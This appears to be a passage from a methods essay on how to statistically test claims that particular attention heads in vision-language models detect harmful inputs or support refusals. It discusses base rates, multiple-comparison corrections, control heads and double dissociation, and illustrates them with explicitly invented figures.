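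Testing many heads weakens the guarantee further. A head that is inactive on 1% of inputs has a 4.9% chance of being active on all 300, so about 50 out of 1,024 such heads would pass. The 5% in the formula can be changed, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a method that allows other levels. To keep the chance of at least one such mistake among 1,024 heads at 5%, the researcher would replace 0.05 with 0.05/1,024. A limit of 1% then requires 988 inputs without a failure.

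### How rare must a false alarm be?

The harm-selective label requires a head to be inactive on almost everything harmless, and most of what users send is harmless. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is harmful, and a head fires on 95% of harmful inputs and 5% of benign ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are harmful and the head fires on 95 of them. It also fires on 4,995 of the 99,900 benign ones. The share of its firings that mark harm is therefore

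$$\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%$$

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign inputs, the share would be 95%, and the head would look like an excellent candidate.

This mistake is known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, examined its consequences for software that detects computer break-ins. Suppose 2 in 100,000 log records belong to an attack. If a detector catches every attack record and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 of the others, about two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If it catches only 70% of the attack records, 58% of its alarms are still correct. The false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate because far more records are harmless than belong to an attack.

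For half of the head's firings to be on harmful inputs, it could fire on at most about 0.1% of benign inputs. By the rule of 3/*n*, a researcher would need to test about 3,000 benign inputs and see no firings to support that figure. For 90% of firings to be on harmful inputs, the limit is about 0.01%, which takes roughly 28,000 benign inputs with no firings. A head that fires on 5% of benign inputs doesn't fit the description "fires only on harm", though that rate may be acceptable for some purposes, since a detector can combine many such heads.

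### Testing a thousand heads at once

If a researcher tests 1,024 heads at the 5% level and none of them responds to harm, about 51 will pass anyway. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, so a head passes only if its p-value is below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.000049. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the head does not respond to harm. With this correction, the chance of one or more false positives is at most 5%.

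A less strict alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, limits the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th with $0.05k/1{,}024$. All heads down to the last one that meets its limit pass. In this invented example, no head below the fifth meets its limit either:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Passes |
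|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.000049 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.00006 | 0.000098 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.00012 | 0.000146 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.00018 | 0.000195 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.00040 | 0.000244 | No |

Bonferroni would keep only the top head. Benjamini–Hochberg suits the search for candidates in step 3, where a few false positives matter little because step 4 tests them again. Unlike Bonferroni's, its guarantee depends on how the heads' results are related.

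Neither correction helps if the dataset is flawed. If the harmful prompts contain more spelling mistakes than the benign ones, a head that responds to spelling mistakes will have a tiny p-value, given enough prompts. If heads in the copy with random weights can also separate the two sets, the separation doesn't depend on anything the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the harder cases as those where an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network. The paper also suggests comparing the model with a version in which only one block is randomised, or with a partly trained version. For refusals, an obvious choice is the same model before safety training.

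A comparison with *B* random draws of heads can't give a p-value below $1/(B+1)$. Twenty draws can just reach the 5% level, but the ten that Basile and colleagues used can't go below 9%. A single head in a layer of 32 has only 31 others to compare it with, so its p-value can't be lower than 3.1%. The researcher can add heads from neighbouring layers, though these match less closely, or test a set of heads, for which there are far more possible controls. Reaching the Bonferroni level of 0.000049 would take more than 20,000 draws. That is feasible if each draw only shuffles labels on stored activations, but hardly feasible if each requires generating hundreds of answers. This is another reason to test only a few candidates by removal.

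### Why random damage and exam scores are weak controls

Matching random heads by layer is necessary, but even then a fall in refusals is weak evidence that the selected heads are specific to refusals, because most random heads matter little to performance. Jiang and colleagues randomly masked up to 10% of the heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B with little effect, and performance fell sharply only above 25%. Masking general heads that the model needs to read any request would therefore also reduce refusals more than masking random heads.

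Multiple-choice exams are a poor way to rule this out. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that models can lose many heads with little effect on their MMLU scores. Such exams use only the probabilities the model assigns to the options at the last position, so a model could pass while being unable to write a coherent paragraph. Captions, translations and long answers are more sensitive tests.

The better control is a set of heads that matters just as much for something else.

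### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face the same difficulty when they infer a brain region's function from an injury. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces the usual solution to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who discussed it in 1955. Damage to the temporal lobes can impair the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. The region might serve vision, or vision might just be more easily disturbed than touch. The evidence that the region serves vision is stronger if damage elsewhere impairs touch but spares vision. Teuber called the combined pattern a **double dissociation**.

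Evidence that removing one set of attention heads harms refusals but not language, while removing another set does the reverse, would support labeling the two sets differently. The table illustrates this pattern with invented figures.

| Heads removed | Harmful requests refused | Caption quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% |
| Refusal set | 40% | 78% |
| Language set | 88% | 45% |
| Random set, same layers | 87% | 76% |

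The language set rules out the explanation that refusals are fragile and captions robust, so that any serious damage would affect refusals first. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023), a study of visual awareness, sets out the general principle that if one measure rises while another falls, they can't both be increasing functions of the same underlying quantity. Between the second and third rows, refusals rise from 40% to 88% and caption quality falls from 78% to 45%, so differences in the total amount of damage can't explain both.

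To call a head harm-selective, a researcher should test the difference between the fall in refusals and the fall in caption quality. Finding that the first is significant and the second isn't is not enough, because the two falls could be nearly the same size. *Wanted*, a paper on single-patient studies, likewise proposes defining dissociations by statistical tests instead of by describing scores.

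The reverse pattern is hard to produce because refusals also depend on language. If removing the language set leaves a model unable to form sentences, it can't refuse either. The language set should therefore affect an ability the model can partly lose, such as describing images accurately. It also shouldn't share heads with the refusal set. Avoiding overlap takes some care, because 18% of the functional heads that Jiang and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-VL-7B served more than one function.

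A double dissociation doesn't prove that two functions have separate machinery. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), Chater gives the example of one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. The same digestive system processes both foods, apart from some small chemical differences. Chater adds that a double dissociation can arise even when two tasks use exactly the same parts, if each task has a backup for a different part.

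Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, found double dissociations in networks with 16 hidden units. One network learned to copy eight binary digits, but to flip the last three if the first four were all the same. Cutting one connection caused errors on 0.4% of the ordinary patterns and 50% of the exceptions. Cutting another caused errors on 41.5% of the ordinary patterns and none of the exceptions. Yet the crucial units and connections had no identifiable function of their own. The result shows that double dissociation can appear without separate modules, although Bullinaria and Chater describe the dissociations as quite weak, and a model with a thousand heads may behave differently.

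The choice of tasks also limits the evidence. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the chip from an early games console, removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Some transistors were necessary only for Donkey Kong, but they carry out simple operations such as addition, and Jonas and Kording doubt that the finding would extend to other games. Similarly, heads that seem to matter only for refusals in two or three tests could carry out a general operation that untested tasks also need.

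Davies argues that separate functions are the best available explanation for a double dissociation, though not a logical consequence of it. That seems right for attention heads too. A double dissociation would be good evidence that some heads support refusal specifically, but it wouldn't show that they are harm-selective, because a head can be active on every input and matter only for refusals.

### Three heads from start to finish

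Suppose a researcher applies the procedure to a vision-language model with 1,024 heads, and three candidates remain after step 3. The new test data has 3,000 benign inputs (100 from each of 30 domains), 300 harmful ones (30 from each of ten categories) and 200 matched pairs. The control heads for each candidate are the 95 other heads in its layer and the two adjacent layers. All the results are invented.

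| Measurement | Head E | Head F | Head G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on benign inputs | 3,000 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 150 of 3,000 |
| Active on harmful inputs | 300 of 300 | 285 of 300 | 210 of 300 |
| AUC on matched pairs, with 95% interval | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.97 (0.95–0.99) | 0.55 (0.49–0.61) |
| Refusals after removal (90% before) | 70% | 90% | 87% |
| Caption quality after removal (80% before) | 50% | 80% | 79% |
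| Controls with at least as large a fall in refusals | 0 of 95 | 60 of 95 | 11 of 95 |

**Head E is general.** It was active on every input in every domain. With 100 inputs per domain, this limits the failure rate in one domain to 3%, or to about 7% if the limit must hold for all 30 domains and all three heads at once. These limits are compatible with "nearly all". There is no sign in the matched pairs that the head's output carries information about harm.

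Removing head E lowered refusals more than removing any control head did. The p-value is 1/96, or about 1%, which is below the corrected threshold of 0.05/3, or about 1.7%. If coherent harmful answers replaced the lost refusals, head E is also refusal-supporting. But caption quality fell even more than refusals did, so the model probably needs this head for most tasks, though someone who counted only refusals would have labeled it a safety head.

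**Head F is harm-selective.** It fired on 95% of harmful inputs and on no benign ones, including news reports about crime and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Its rate of firing on benign inputs is below 0.14%, after correcting for three candidates. If 1 input in 1,000 is harmful, at least 41% of its firings would be on harmful inputs, assuming that the 95% is accurate and that real traffic resembles the sample. The matched pairs show that wording and topic don't explain its response, and no head in the copy with random weights had an AUC close to Head F's.

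Removing head F changed nothing, so it isn't refusal-supporting on its own. Another head may carry the same signal, which the researcher could test by removing likely substitutes along with head F. The harm-selective label would be wrong if head F also fired regularly on a benign domain outside the sample. Finding a similar head in an unrelated model would be evidence that the type is common, but the label for this model doesn't depend on it.

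**Head G stays unclassified.** It was inactive on 95% of benign inputs, so it isn't general. It fired on the other 150 benign inputs, which were 90 of the 100 medical images and 60 of the 100 news photographs of accidents, so it isn't harm-selective either. With equal numbers of harmful and benign inputs, classifying them by whether the head fired would be 82.5% accurate, above the 80% mark that Zheng and colleagues used for their probes. In real traffic with 1 harmful input in 1,000, only 1.4% of the inputs it fired on would be harmful.

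The evidence doesn't settle whether the other two labels apply. On the matched pairs, the interval for the head's AUC includes 0.5, so the researcher can't tell whether its output carries any information about harm beyond what the topic provides. Refusals fell by three percentage points, but 11 of the 95 control heads had at least as large an effect.

Head G fired on every input in the seven harmful categories that involve physical danger, and on none about fraud, privacy or forgery. It may respond to injuries, but the researcher got that idea from these results, so they can't confirm it. A fair test needs new images of injured and uninjured people, each paired once with a harmful request and once with a harmless one.
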